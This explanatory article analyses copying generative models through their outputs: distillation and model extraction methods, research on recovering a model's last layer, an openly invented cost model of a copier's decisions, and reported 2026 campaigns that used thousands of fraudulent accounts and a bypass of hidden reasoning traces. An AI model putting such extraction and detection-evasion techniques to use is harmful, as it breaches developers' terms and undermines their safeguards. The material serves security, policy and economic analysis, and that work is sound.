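# Copying generative models through their outputs: what the outputs are worth and what copying costs

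## What is taken when a generative model is copied?

A generative model is an AI model that produces text, code, images, sound or video on request. Its developer trains it by running a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs come close to the examples in a very large body of data. Anyone who has the finished parameters and enough computers can run the model. Some developers publish their parameters, but the companies with the strongest models mostly keep theirs private and sell access through chat products and an API. Through the API, a customer's program sends a prompt to the model, which stays on the owner's computers, and gets an answer back. For text, the owner charges by the token, the unit in which text models read and write, which is about three quarters of an English word.

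This arrangement keeps the parameters private but gives customers the answers. A customer can store every exchange (one request together with its answer), and a large store of exchanges has the form of a training set. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Security researchers study much the same practice under the name model extraction, which means reproducing a model's behaviour, or some of its parameters, using only its answers to queries. Definitions of extraction vary. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it as obtaining a model's architecture and parameters, while RAND's *Model Extraction* defines it as duplicating what the model does. The difference matters because having a model's parameters copied is a very different loss from having its behaviour copied.

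### From prompts to a student

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides model extraction into choosing queries, collecting responses and training. The copier picks N prompts x₁ … x_N, sends them to the teacher M, and records the pairs (xᵢ, M(xᵢ)). The copier then uses these pairs, and not the teacher's parameters, to train a student M′ to minimize the sum of L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)), where L measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's.

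Much of the skill is in choosing the prompts. A copier who wants a good programming model sends programming tasks, varied enough that the student model learns more than a handful of stock replies. Collecting the replies is mostly a matter of sending enough prompts and paying for the answers, but reasoning traces are harder to get. Many current models write out this step-by-step working before the final answer, and developers often hide it from customers. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, imitators value these traces highly and have looked for ways to obtain them.

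The copier then filters the outputs, throwing out refusals, duplicates and wrong answers. A program can check code or arithmetic, but a person or another model has to judge an essay or a picture.

The copier usually starts with an existing smaller model that has a general grasp of language and fine-tunes it, which means continuing its training on the chosen exchanges. With text, this smaller model, the student, reads a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible first token of the reply. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's actual token more likely, and the process repeats for each subsequent token. According to the Forum's brief, the result depends on how many outputs the copier could obtain and how much computing power it can use for training.

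So the copier needs a working laboratory of its own. Helen Toner, interim director of a Georgetown University centre on technology and security and a former OpenAI board member, made this point to senators who had been hearing about theft (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She said that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of building a model, but not take the whole model.

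A student model can also learn from tasks or scores supplied by the teacher, working out its own solutions instead of imitating the teacher's answers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes both methods in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Some copiers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and scores guide its training. Others had Claude do the scoring.

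### The file, one layer, and the behaviour

Talk of "stealing a model" runs together three events that have little in common.

An intruder or a disloyal employee may copy the parameter file without using the API. Toner estimates that for a leading model this file runs to several terabytes, so smuggling it out would be awkward but possible. Whoever gets it has the teacher itself, with all its capabilities, without needing the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. The thief can also modify the model freely.

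An attacker can also work out some of a model's parameters from its answers alone. The best-known case, now mostly of historical interest, is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in API fees. Just before it produces a token, a text model holds a list of h internal numbers, and its last layer multiplies that list by a matrix to give one score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. Since l is much larger than h (32,000 against 4,096 in one open model), the lists of scores all lie in a space of only h dimensions. Once an attacker has collected somewhat more than h of these lists, every new one is a linear combination of earlier ones. The point at which that happens reveals h, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and the same calculation yields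 the matrix, up to an unknown linear transformation.

OpenAI confirmed the sizes. For two versions of its larger GPT-3.5 model, the researchers recovered only the size, and estimated that recovering the full matrix would cost roughly $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

That was the first time anyone had extracted precise parameters from a commercial language model, but the method recovers only a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model on which the researchers tested it, the last layer holds about 262 million of some 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers underneath, because those are not linear, and they expected no immediate practical consequences from the loss of the last layer. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs anyway. Zhao and colleagues still considered full recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

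The remaining option is to copy the model's behaviour, as distillation does. That this works is less obvious than it now seems. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) thought that the habit of identifying a model's knowledge with its parameter values had held researchers back. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a model with a quite different structure could learn.

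Their test used images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the researchers trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities as well as the correct labels, its errors fell to 74. The probabilities help because they show which wrong answers are nearly right, for example that one 2 looks a little like a 3 and another looks a little like a 7. In a variant of the test, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, so it could learn the shape of a 3 only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. After they corrected a single number, the smaller network's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

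### As good as the teacher, or the same as the teacher

A copy of a model's behaviour can succeed in two senses, and *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) introduced the names now commonly used for them. Accuracy extraction aims for a student that does the task as well as the teacher, and is measured by the probability that the student's answer is correct. Fidelity extraction aims for a student that gives the same answers as the teacher, mistakes included, and is measured by the probability that the two agree. If a teacher is right 90% of the time and a student is always right, the student has perfect accuracy but 90% fidelity.

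Whether a copier wants accuracy or fidelity depends on the motive. Someone who wants to use or sell the student cares about accuracy and has no reason to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Fidelity matters for reconnaissance, when the copier plans to study the student to find inputs that will fool the teacher, or to learn whether a particular record was in the teacher's training data.

Accuracy is the much easier goal. In one experiment, the teacher correctly identified 97.36% of digits in photographs of house numbers. A student trained on the teacher's labels for 250 images, along with many unlabelled images, reached 95.82%. With 4,000 labels, it reached 97.07%.

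There is a limit to a copy's fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues trained students to classify pictures of clothing and gave them every advantage, including the teacher's exact training images and settings. The students agreed with the teacher on about 93.4% of test images. Fixing the random starting values and the order of the training data raised this only to 93.7%, because small irregularities in the chips' arithmetic still changed the course of training. Without those controls, agreement on random noise was about 60%.

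Recovering the exact parameters from behaviour is impossible for networks of this type, because many sets of parameters compute the same function. For example, if the numbers going into one unit are doubled and those coming out are halved, no query can detect the change. The most a copier could hope for is a student that matches the teacher on every possible input. NIST's guide cites the paper for the claim that extracting such a student is NP-hard, which roughly means that no efficient general method is likely to exist. The paper's theorem is narrower and concerns the difficulty of checking whether two networks are equivalent when both sets of parameters are known. A separate theorem shows that some specially constructed networks would take exponentially many queries to extract.

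All this is a minor obstacle for a rival selling to the same customers. They pay for a working program or a usable picture, and do not mind if another model would have produced a different one. Copy quality is how close the student comes to the teacher on the tasks customers pay for, so it is similar to accuracy. It is harder to measure than accuracy on house numbers, because there is no single correct essay to compare against.

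### From labels to finished work

Early research dealt with classifiers, models that sort an input into categories such as spam or not spam. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) ran the first extraction attacks on commercial services of this kind. They attacked models they had trained in their own accounts.

Some of the attacks needed no training. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a confidence value between 0 and 1, so it has d + 1 unknown numbers. The services reported confidence values to many decimal places, so each query supplied one equation, and d + 1 queries were generally enough to solve for all the unknowns. The researchers extracted a digit classifier from Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy matched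 the original on every input they tried. Extracting a decision tree from BigML took 4,013 queries. BigML charged $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription, so those queries would cost between about 40 cents and $20.

Tramèr and colleagues also noted that a service may plan to recover the cost of training by charging for predictions, and that this plan fails if a customer can extract the model for less than they would have paid for predictions.

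Still, a classifier's answers are worth little by themselves. In 2016, Google charged as little as $0.50 per 1,000 queries, or a twentieth of a cent per label. A label is also useless for training without the input it describes, which the copier has to supply. When Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, they assumed the attacker already had up to 1.3 million suitable photographs and wanted only the labels. Each label identified one of 1,000 categories, which is about ten bits of information, plus whatever the confidence scores added.

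A generative text model answers a request for a 750-word report with about 1,000 tokens, each of them a separate prediction for a student model to learn from. The copier needs to supply only the request, and can have a model write that too. The report is also the finished product, so the same file has both a use value, which is what it is worth to a customer who wants a report, and a training value, which is what it is worth to someone who trains a model on it.

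The owner of a generative model can withhold less of its output than the owner of a classifier can. A classifier service could stop reporting confidence values and still tell its customers what they wanted to know. Tramèr and colleagues found that extraction was still possible without those values, but took up to 100 times as many queries for some types of model. The owner of a generative model can similarly hide the reasoning trace, but not the essay, code or picture, because the customer has paid for it.

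### With and without permission

Most distillation is routine. Large models are expensive to run, so developers train smaller models on their outputs and sell the smaller models at a lower price. Toner told the Senate committee that Google's Gemini Flash models are distilled from larger Gemini models. Some developers also offer a distillation tool that lets customers train a small model on a large one's answers for a narrow job. Developers who publish their models may permit distillation in the licence.

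Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's owner forbids it, usually through terms of service that bar customers from using outputs to build a competing model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported breaches by Chinese companies in early 2026. Toner describes these as contract violations and leaves open whether they might also count as improper acquisition of trade secrets.

The terms used for distillation are often loaded. Anthropic calls it "illicit", the Frontier Model Forum calls it "adversarial", and three US security agencies chose "malicious" for a September 2026 warning, reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). These words describe the copier and its purposes. The announcement of the warning, which appears in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*,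 calls distillation a valid training method that companies can misuse. Valid use and misuse both involve prompting a model, collecting its answers, filtering them and training another model on them.

Permission tends to bring better access. A developer that distils its own model can train the student on the teacher's full probabilities for every token, or on its internal activations, whereas an outsider normally sees only the text. Hinton and colleagues' results with digits suggest that the outsider's student therefore learns less from each example, so the outsider needs more exchanges or better-chosen ones.

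Academics often distil commercial models in their research, and Toner says the field largely accepts this as long as they are not building a commercial competitor. A university group and a rival company could send the same prompts and train the same student model, and only the company would be in trouble.

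## When does copying a model pay?

The developer charges by the token and usually doesn't know what customers will do with the answers, so a university group and a rival company pay the same price for the same prompts. The price is therefore a poor guide to what a copier gains, and anyone calculating whether copying pays has to separate an output's price from its use value and its training value.

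### Price, use value and training value

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) defines the customer's gain from buying text as its value minus its price, and the seller's gain as the price minus the cost of generating it. That cost grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so a fixed price per token is a natural way to cover it. But the text's value to the customer depends on qualities other than length, such as whether a story is gripping or code is correct. At $50 per million output tokens, the price *Meta Sparks A Price War* gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 1,000 tokens cost five cents whether they contain a birthday poem or the fix for a fault that has stopped a factory.

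The value of an exchange as a training example depends partly on what else the buyer could train on. Beren (2026), a developer at the AI company Zyphra, points out in the post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that Western developers get much of their best training data from human experts, through contractors such as Scale, Surge and Mercor that earn billions of dollars. Beren suspects that Chinese developers prefer model outputs because these are "vastly cheaper" and nearly as good. If an expert charges $100 for a worked solution, and a generated solution would train the buyer's model just as well, the generated solution is worth up to $100 as training data, though it sells for cents.

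The training value of a teacher's outputs also depends on the student. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, trained students of three sizes on answers from nine teachers, using only questions that all nine had answered correctly. The more accurate teachers did not consistently produce better students. In a larger experiment with 30 teachers, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 89% on a set of school maths problems after training on correct answers chosen to suit it. The same student scored 21% after training on answers that were also correct but were chosen by a common rule based on how predictable their wording was.

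*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) found something similar with two models that anyone can download. Student models trained on QwQ-32B's outputs did better than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, even though R1 itself scored well above QwQ-32B on several of the tests.

A more expensive teacher model is sometimes worth the money. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes training a student model to write machine-checkable proofs about software. When allowed 100 attempts at each task, the student reached 39% accuracy after training on exchanges from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong commercial model, and 15% after training on exchanges from the lightweight o4-mini. A copier cannot tell from a model's price or ranking how useful its outputs will be for training, and has to buy a sample and try it.

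The seller is at a disadvantage because it cannot tell whether a customer will use an answer once or train a model on it. A customer can request a program in March and add it to a training set in June, on computers the seller cannot see. High volume and unusual request patterns reveal some copiers, but according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, copiers have found ways to make their requests hard to distinguish from normal use. Cloud companies that resell models may also promise customers not to share their exchanges with the developer, as Amazon does.

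A few companies set terms for training on their models' outputs. OpenAI's distillation tool, announced in *Model Distillation in the API* (2024), kept the student model on OpenAI's own platform, so the company could see the training it had permitted.

Meta has gone further and set a separate price for training rights, though as a buyer. For the same model, *Muse Spark*, it charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens to customers who keep their exchanges out of its training, and $0.10 and $0.20 to those who let it train on their prompts and answers. For an exchange with 1,000 tokens each way, Meta gives up about half a cent. That is only a rough price for the training rights, since the discount also brings in customers. Meta can offer the discount because the exchanges are already on its own computers and it needs only permission to train on them. A developer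 selling training rights to outsiders would have to rely on copiers to admit they are copying and pay more.

A developer and a direct rival may be unable to agree on a price for copying the developer's model. CNAS argues that developers lose more by enabling a competitor than they earn from its API fees, which would explain why their terms forbid such copying instead of charging extra for it.

### A model of the copier's decision

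The model below is this reference's own illustration. It comes from no published study, and its figures are invented.

A copier buys n exchanges at a cost of c dollars each, where c includes the API fee and the cost of training on one more exchange. Copy quality runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning as good as the teacher, and rises with n as follows:

quality = 1 − e^(−n/N)

The number N sets how fast quality rises. Buying N exchanges gives a quality of 63%, 2N gives 86% and 3N gives 95%, so each batch adds less than the one before. A perfect copy would earn R dollars over its life, after the cost of running it, and a worse copy earns R times its quality. The copier's surplus is then

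R(1 − e^(−n/N)) − cn

One more exchange adds (R/N)·e^(−n/N) to revenue and c to costs. The copier should keep buying until the two are equal, which happens at

n = N·ln(R/(cN))

The first exchange adds the most revenue, R/N. If even that is less than c, no exchange is worth buying. So copying pays only if R is greater than cN, meaning that a perfect copy would earn more than N exchanges cost. At the best n, quality is 1 − cN/R.

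The table takes N as 2 million and compares text at $0.30 per exchange with video clips at $4 each.

| Copier | R | Best n | Spending on exchanges | Quality | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | $50 million | 8.85 million | $2.7 million | 98.8% | $46.7 million |
| Video | $50 million | 3.67 million | $14.7 million | 84% | $27.3 million |
| Text | $5 million | 4.24 million | $1.3 million | 88% | $3.1 million |
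| Video | $5 million | 0 | $0 | none | $0 |

When R is $50 million, the video copier spends over five times as much as the text copier and ends up with a worse copy. When R is $5 million, the video copier buys nothing, because the first clip would cost $4 and add only $2.50 of revenue. The text copier still makes a decent profit.

In this model, raising the price is a crude way to stop copying. To stop a copier with R at $50 million, the owner would have to charge more than $25 per exchange, which is about six times the video price and more than 80 times the text price. Ordinary customers would have left long before then. Doubling the price would cut either copier's order by 1.39 million exchanges, which is 38% of the video order but only 16% of the text order. The text copier's total spending would rise to about $4.5 million.

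Something like the threshold seems to hold in practice. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disputes a claim that Chinese developers use Claude Fable to guide their models during reinforcement learning. He thinks the gain would be modest and that nobody could afford to use such an expensive model that way.

The smooth quality curve is the weakest part of the model, though it has some support. Guha and colleagues' students scored higher as the training set grew from 316 to 31,600 exchanges, and the researchers went on to build a set of 1.2 million. But *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) reports one student that did best with half of the available exchanges and got worse with more. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that improving the teacher can eventually harm the student, because a small student struggles to match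 a very capable teacher. A copier facing such a limit may never get close to a quality of 1, however much it buys, and should count on only part of R.

N also varies between copiers. In Guha and colleagues' experiments, student models trained on the best source of programming questions averaged about 17 points more across maths, programming and science tests than those trained on the worst, with the same number of exchanges. A copier who chooses prompts well therefore has a smaller N and a lower threshold. Two million is still a sensible order of magnitude for text, since Lambert puts typical fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts.

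### Fixed costs and the risk of being caught

So far the only cost counted is that of exchanges. The copier also needs researchers, computers and a starting model, which together cost F regardless of n. If the copier has a probability p of being caught and would then lose L, its expected loss is pL. Copying then pays only if the surplus in the table is greater than F + pL, a stricter test than R > cN.

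Suppose F is $20 million, the chance of being caught is 25% and the loss if caught is $20 million. The copier then has to cover $25 million on average. With R at $50 million, the text copier makes an average profit of $21.7 million and the video copier makes $2.3 million. If the chance of being caught rises to 40%, the video copier loses money on average. Fixed costs also make it easier for the owner to deter copying by raising the price. When the copier has $25 million to cover, a price of about $4.70 per exchange makes copying unprofitable, compared with the $25 needed before.

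Fixed costs can be large in practice. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that most of the computing cost of reinforcement learning comes from generating attempts, which the student has to do itself, so buying answers from a teacher does not remove that cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, compared the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, with estimates of what their models took to train. It found that final training runs used only a minority of their research computing. If these companies were simply following a path others had found, they would probably spend less on experiments. MiniMax's figures fit that idea a little and Z.ai's do not, and Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive.

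However, Bruegel (2025), an economics think tank in Brussels, argues that distilling reasoning traces from large teacher models lets developers shift spending from initial training on huge bodies of text to cheaper fine-tuning.

F should include only the costs that copying adds, so it depends on who is copying. A company that already has researchers, computers and a model of its own would pay for most of them anyway, so its F may be close to zero. An outsider would have to build a laboratory first. The three companies Anthropic accused in early 2026 (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) were all established developers, as one would expect if F is lower for such companies.

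If the copier is caught, a fine or sanction that does not depend on the number of exchanges belongs in L. A blocked account is closer to a running cost. CNAS found that at least one reseller of unauthorised access lists a "ban cost" beside its other expenses. If blocked accounts add ten cents to each text exchange, c rises from $0.30 to $0.40 and the best n falls from 8.85 million to 8.27 million. The copier still keeps every answer it stored before the block.

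Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, reaches a related conclusion about governments trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. In that framework, each actor compares a capability's value with the cost of acquiring it, and raising the cost changes the choice only for actors near the margin. In the figures here, a video copier with R at $9 million would buy some clips at $4 and none at $5. The same percentage increase would hardly affect a text copier with R at $50 million. Sytsma adds that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall as hardware and methods improve, so a barrier that works this year may stop working even if nobody changes it.

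### When outputs are worth more

Developers of more valuable outputs may face no greater threat from copiers, because they can charge more for those outputs. If customers gain more from each output, a copy can earn more, so R rises. But if the owner raises its price in proportion, c rises too, and the best n stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of R to cN.

If both R and c double for the video copier, to $100 million and $8, it buys the same 3.67 million clips and reaches the same 84% quality, but its surplus doubles from $27.3 million to $54.7 million. After subtracting the $25 million of fixed costs and expected loss, its net gain rises from $2.3 million to $29.7 million. If only R doubles, the copier buys about 5 million clips and reaches 92%. If only c doubles, quality drops to 68% and the surplus falls to $15.8 million, which no longer covers the $25 million.

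Whether copying pays therefore depends largely on whether the price follows value, which it often does. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found 200-fold differences between the prices of a single company's models, about ten times more than differences in cost could explain. Economists call this versioning, which means selling several grades of a product so that customers who value it more pay more.

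Competition, however, lowers the price of examples. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 at a fraction of the output prices of its nearest rivals, which charged $25 to $50 per million tokens. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that other developers' prices included "very high margins". A copier does best where customers value the outputs highly and several sellers compete to supply them, because R is then high and c is low. An output that only one company can produce brings a copier more revenue, but that company can also charge more for the examples.

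Flat pricing also helps the copier. For a given model, a provider charges the same price per token however good the answer is. A copier can therefore ask only the questions whose answers it most wants to train on, and pay the same rate as customers who want routine emails and summaries.

### Rival copiers and the ageing of copies

In the model, one copier has R to itself. If m equally good copiers share it, each can earn only R/m, and the threshold becomes R/m > cN. If R were $50 million and there were no fixed costs, up to 83 text copiers or six video copiers could profitably buy at least some exchanges. If each had fixed costs of $25 million, only one could profit. A second text copier would cut each one's surplus before fixed costs to $22.2 million, so both would lose money.

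Copiers are more likely to undercut one another than to divide the market at unchanged prices, as assumed above. The essay *Unit economics vs the singularity* argues that if distilled models perform about as well as their teachers, competition will push prices down to the cost of computing each answer. R, which is what remains after that cost, would then be close to zero for everyone.

The market has moved some way in that direction. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a 600-fold fall in prices. It also reports that market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086, on an index where a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. Copying is at most one of several causes, since hardware and training methods have also improved.

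A copier can create its own competitors. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, other Chinese developers can distil them from its model. If the first copier publishes its parameters, the others can generate as many exchanges as they like, paying for computing but not the API fees that the first copier paid.

A copy also loses value as other models catch up. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Perhaps half a year after someone copies today's best model, customers will be able to get something as good for free or for very little.

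Making the copy takes up part of that time. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a company that learns a rival's methods on the day of release still needs about three months for a new training run. Fine-tuning on bought exchanges can be quicker, so three months is a cautious figure. A perfect copy is assumed to earn $12.5 million a month until a free model matches it. If free models are seven months behind the teacher, the copy has four months to earn money and R is $50 million, as in the table. If they are four months behind, it has one month and R is $12.5 million. The text copier's surplus then falls to about $10 million and the video copier's to less than $1 million, so neither could cover $25 million of fixed costs and expected loss.

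This probably exaggerates the drop, because some customers will keep paying for an older model that is cheap or already built into their software. But there is a drop, and copiers act as if speed matters. According to CNAS, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Interconnects expected Claude's outputs to lose their value as training data for AI agents within months, as other models became as good at that work.

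### Copying for capability

Some copiers want a model for reasons other than revenue. A government may want a capable model for its own use, and a company may want one to attract investors or to build its next model on. The same test applies if R is the amount the copier would pay for a perfect copy, but competition then discourages copying much less. For example, a ministry that wants a model for its own staff does not care how many others have one.

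Many developers accept a loss on individual models. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of publishing a model cover less than half of the immediate costs, and conclude that companies must do it for longer-term reasons. A developer that plans to give its model away has no sales to lose to rivals who copy it.

Some copiers are mainly buying computing power. Interconnects describes companies that have more money than they can spend on chips, because chips are scarce or export controls block the purchase. An API lets such a company generate training data on another company's chips, paying as it goes instead of committing to a large cluster. The outputs may be worth buying even if the company could have produced similar data itself with enough hardware. Olmo 3, a university-style project, did much the same with donated computing credits.

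These other motives make it harder to judge from a copier's behaviour how much copying helps. CNAS argues that if distillation were not worthwhile for the Chinese companies accused of it, using it would be "a remarkable strategic error". This is a reasonable argument, but text exchanges are cheap, and buying them shows only that a company expected to gain more than it spent. Some of the purchases may have been experiments. Interconnects says that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were probably the work of a small team and would have a negligible effect on its next model.

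### The alternatives to copying

R should be the extra revenue that a perfect copy would bring over the copier's best alternative. If a perfect copy would bring in $20 million and the best alternative $15 million, the copier gains only $5 million by copying.

A developer could instead build the ability independently. Beren thinks Chinese developers could do this if they lost access to American models, either by hiring experts at home or by having a model learn from its own successful attempts. DeepSeek did the latter in an early experiment, training a reasoning model with no examples from a teacher, though the result was less efficient and somewhat erratic. If Beren is right, distillation saves money and time but rarely determines whether a competent developer can build a model at all. Epoch AI's estimate is consistent with this view. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation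 can cut the computing needed for a given level of ability several-fold. That would be a large saving, but probably too small to offset a rival's tenfold advantage in computing power.

The other alternative is to use a free teacher. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used outputs from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 as starting data for fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Sequoia is an investor with interests in the industry, but its example shows a legal route. The developer has no accounts to lose and pays only for computing on each exchange. Lambert adds that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, and that open models may be easier to work with.

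Suppose the copier could use a free teacher to build a model that earns 70% of R. With R at $50 million, a closed teacher can then add at most $15 million. Assume that closing this gap takes the same N and that the copier would pay the fixed costs either way. Besides the outputs themselves, the only added cost of copying the closed teacher is then the $5 million expected loss from being caught. The text copier would spend $1.9 million on exchanges and end up $7.5 million better off than with the free teacher. The video copier would spend $5 million on clips to gain $7 million in revenue, and after the expected loss it would be $3 million worse off than with the free teacher.

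## What does it cost to imitate a text model, and which outputs do imitators want?

The illustrative text copier's price of $0.30 per exchange was invented, but it is close to what a copier of one of the strongest text models would pay at list prices. The first copiers of text models paid far less because they wanted short answers.

### Small copies

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University wanted a cheap model that followed instructions the way OpenAI's models did. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) describes how they started with 175 human-written instructions and answers and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate more like them. This gave them 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500, or just under a cent each. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on this set, which Futurism reported cost less than another $100. The resulting model behaved much like text-davinci-003 in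 many respects. Stanford later withdrew it, partly because it tended to produce misinformation.

Later that year, Birch, Hackett and colleagues, in *Model Leeching*, copied a single skill from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They gave it about 100,000 questions from SQuAD, a public collection that pairs each question with a passage containing the answer, and had it pick out the answers. This took 48 hours and cost $50. About a sixth of the queries failed or returned faulty replies, which left 83,335 usable examples. A far smaller model trained on these examples gave exactly the right answer 75% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-3.5. Its answers matched GPT-3.5's word for word in 73% of cases.

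Birch and colleagues also trained students on the human answers that come with SQuAD, and these did about as well on the test as the students trained on GPT-3.5's answers. They estimated that a commercial labelling service would have charged $3,600, which is 72 times what they paid. But they already had the questions, whereas someone who wants to copy a general assistant has no ready-made collection covering everything its customers ask.

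By 2025 researchers were also getting results from fewer, longer examples. The s1 project trained a reasoning model on only about 1,000 examples, each with the reasoning written out. If each example were 10,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens, the set would cost $150.

All of these projects started from a model that somebody else had already trained, so the sums cover only the last step.

### The large campaigns

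A company that wants to compete with the teacher model collects outputs on a larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so these companies had no permitted way to buy the answers or train on them.

MiniMax collected most of them, over 13 million. It wanted examples of agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task in many steps and runs commands as it goes, and of Claude using and coordinating software tools. Anthropic spotted this campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so it saw the company switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

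Moonshot collected over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through hundreds of accounts. It sought outputs on reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision, and building agents that operate a computer. Later it tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, with just over 150,000 exchanges. It covered reasoning on many kinds of tasks and grading answers against a list of criteria. DeepSeek also had Claude write replies that would get past Chinese censors when asked politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects.

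A larger case followed in June. Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had collected more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The operators used almost 25,000 accounts, so the average account sent only about 26 requests a day, which would not be unusual for a programmer working with an AI agent. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, lists agentic reasoning, software engineering and long tasks among the targets.

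Google and OpenAI have reported smaller numbers. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google counted over 100,000 requests to its Gemini models in one campaign. CNAS describes the campaign as an attempt to extract reasoning traces and notes that Google did not say who was responsible.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the campaign's operators had found a way to obtain model reasoning that it hides from customers. The following figures come from a news report by Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. By 28 July, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says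 it had shut the campaign down.

The US government makes the broadest accusation in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the 8 September advisory that used the word "malicious". The agencies accuse the four Chinese companies above, along with StepFun and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. For several of the companies, they list the teacher models and the skills copied. They also say that distillation is the core of these companies' development.

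### The token bill

Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not their length or price. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, guessed that each one contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which comes to 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, they would cost $2.25 million to $6 million, or 15 to 37.5 cents per exchange.

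The table makes the same assumptions for each campaign separately.

| Copier | Exchanges | Tokens | Cost at $15 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | $4.3–10.8 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | $2.0–4.9 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | $0.5–1.3 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | $23,000–56,000 |
| Unnamed copier of Gemini | 100,000 | 1–2.5 billion | $15,000–38,000 |

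A price of $15 may be too low for the strongest models. Later in 2026, the nearest rivals that Meta undercut were charging $25 to $50 per million output tokens. Lambert's range would cost $3.75 million to $10 million at $25 and $7.5 million to $20 million at $50.

Those figures price every token as output, but developers usually charge less for input. An agent repairing a program has to send the model the relevant files and the result of each command, so most of the tokens may be input. If three quarters of them are, and input costs a fifth as much as output, the average price is 40% of the output price. With output at $25 per million tokens, the average is $10 per million, and the total bill is between $1.5 million and $4 million.

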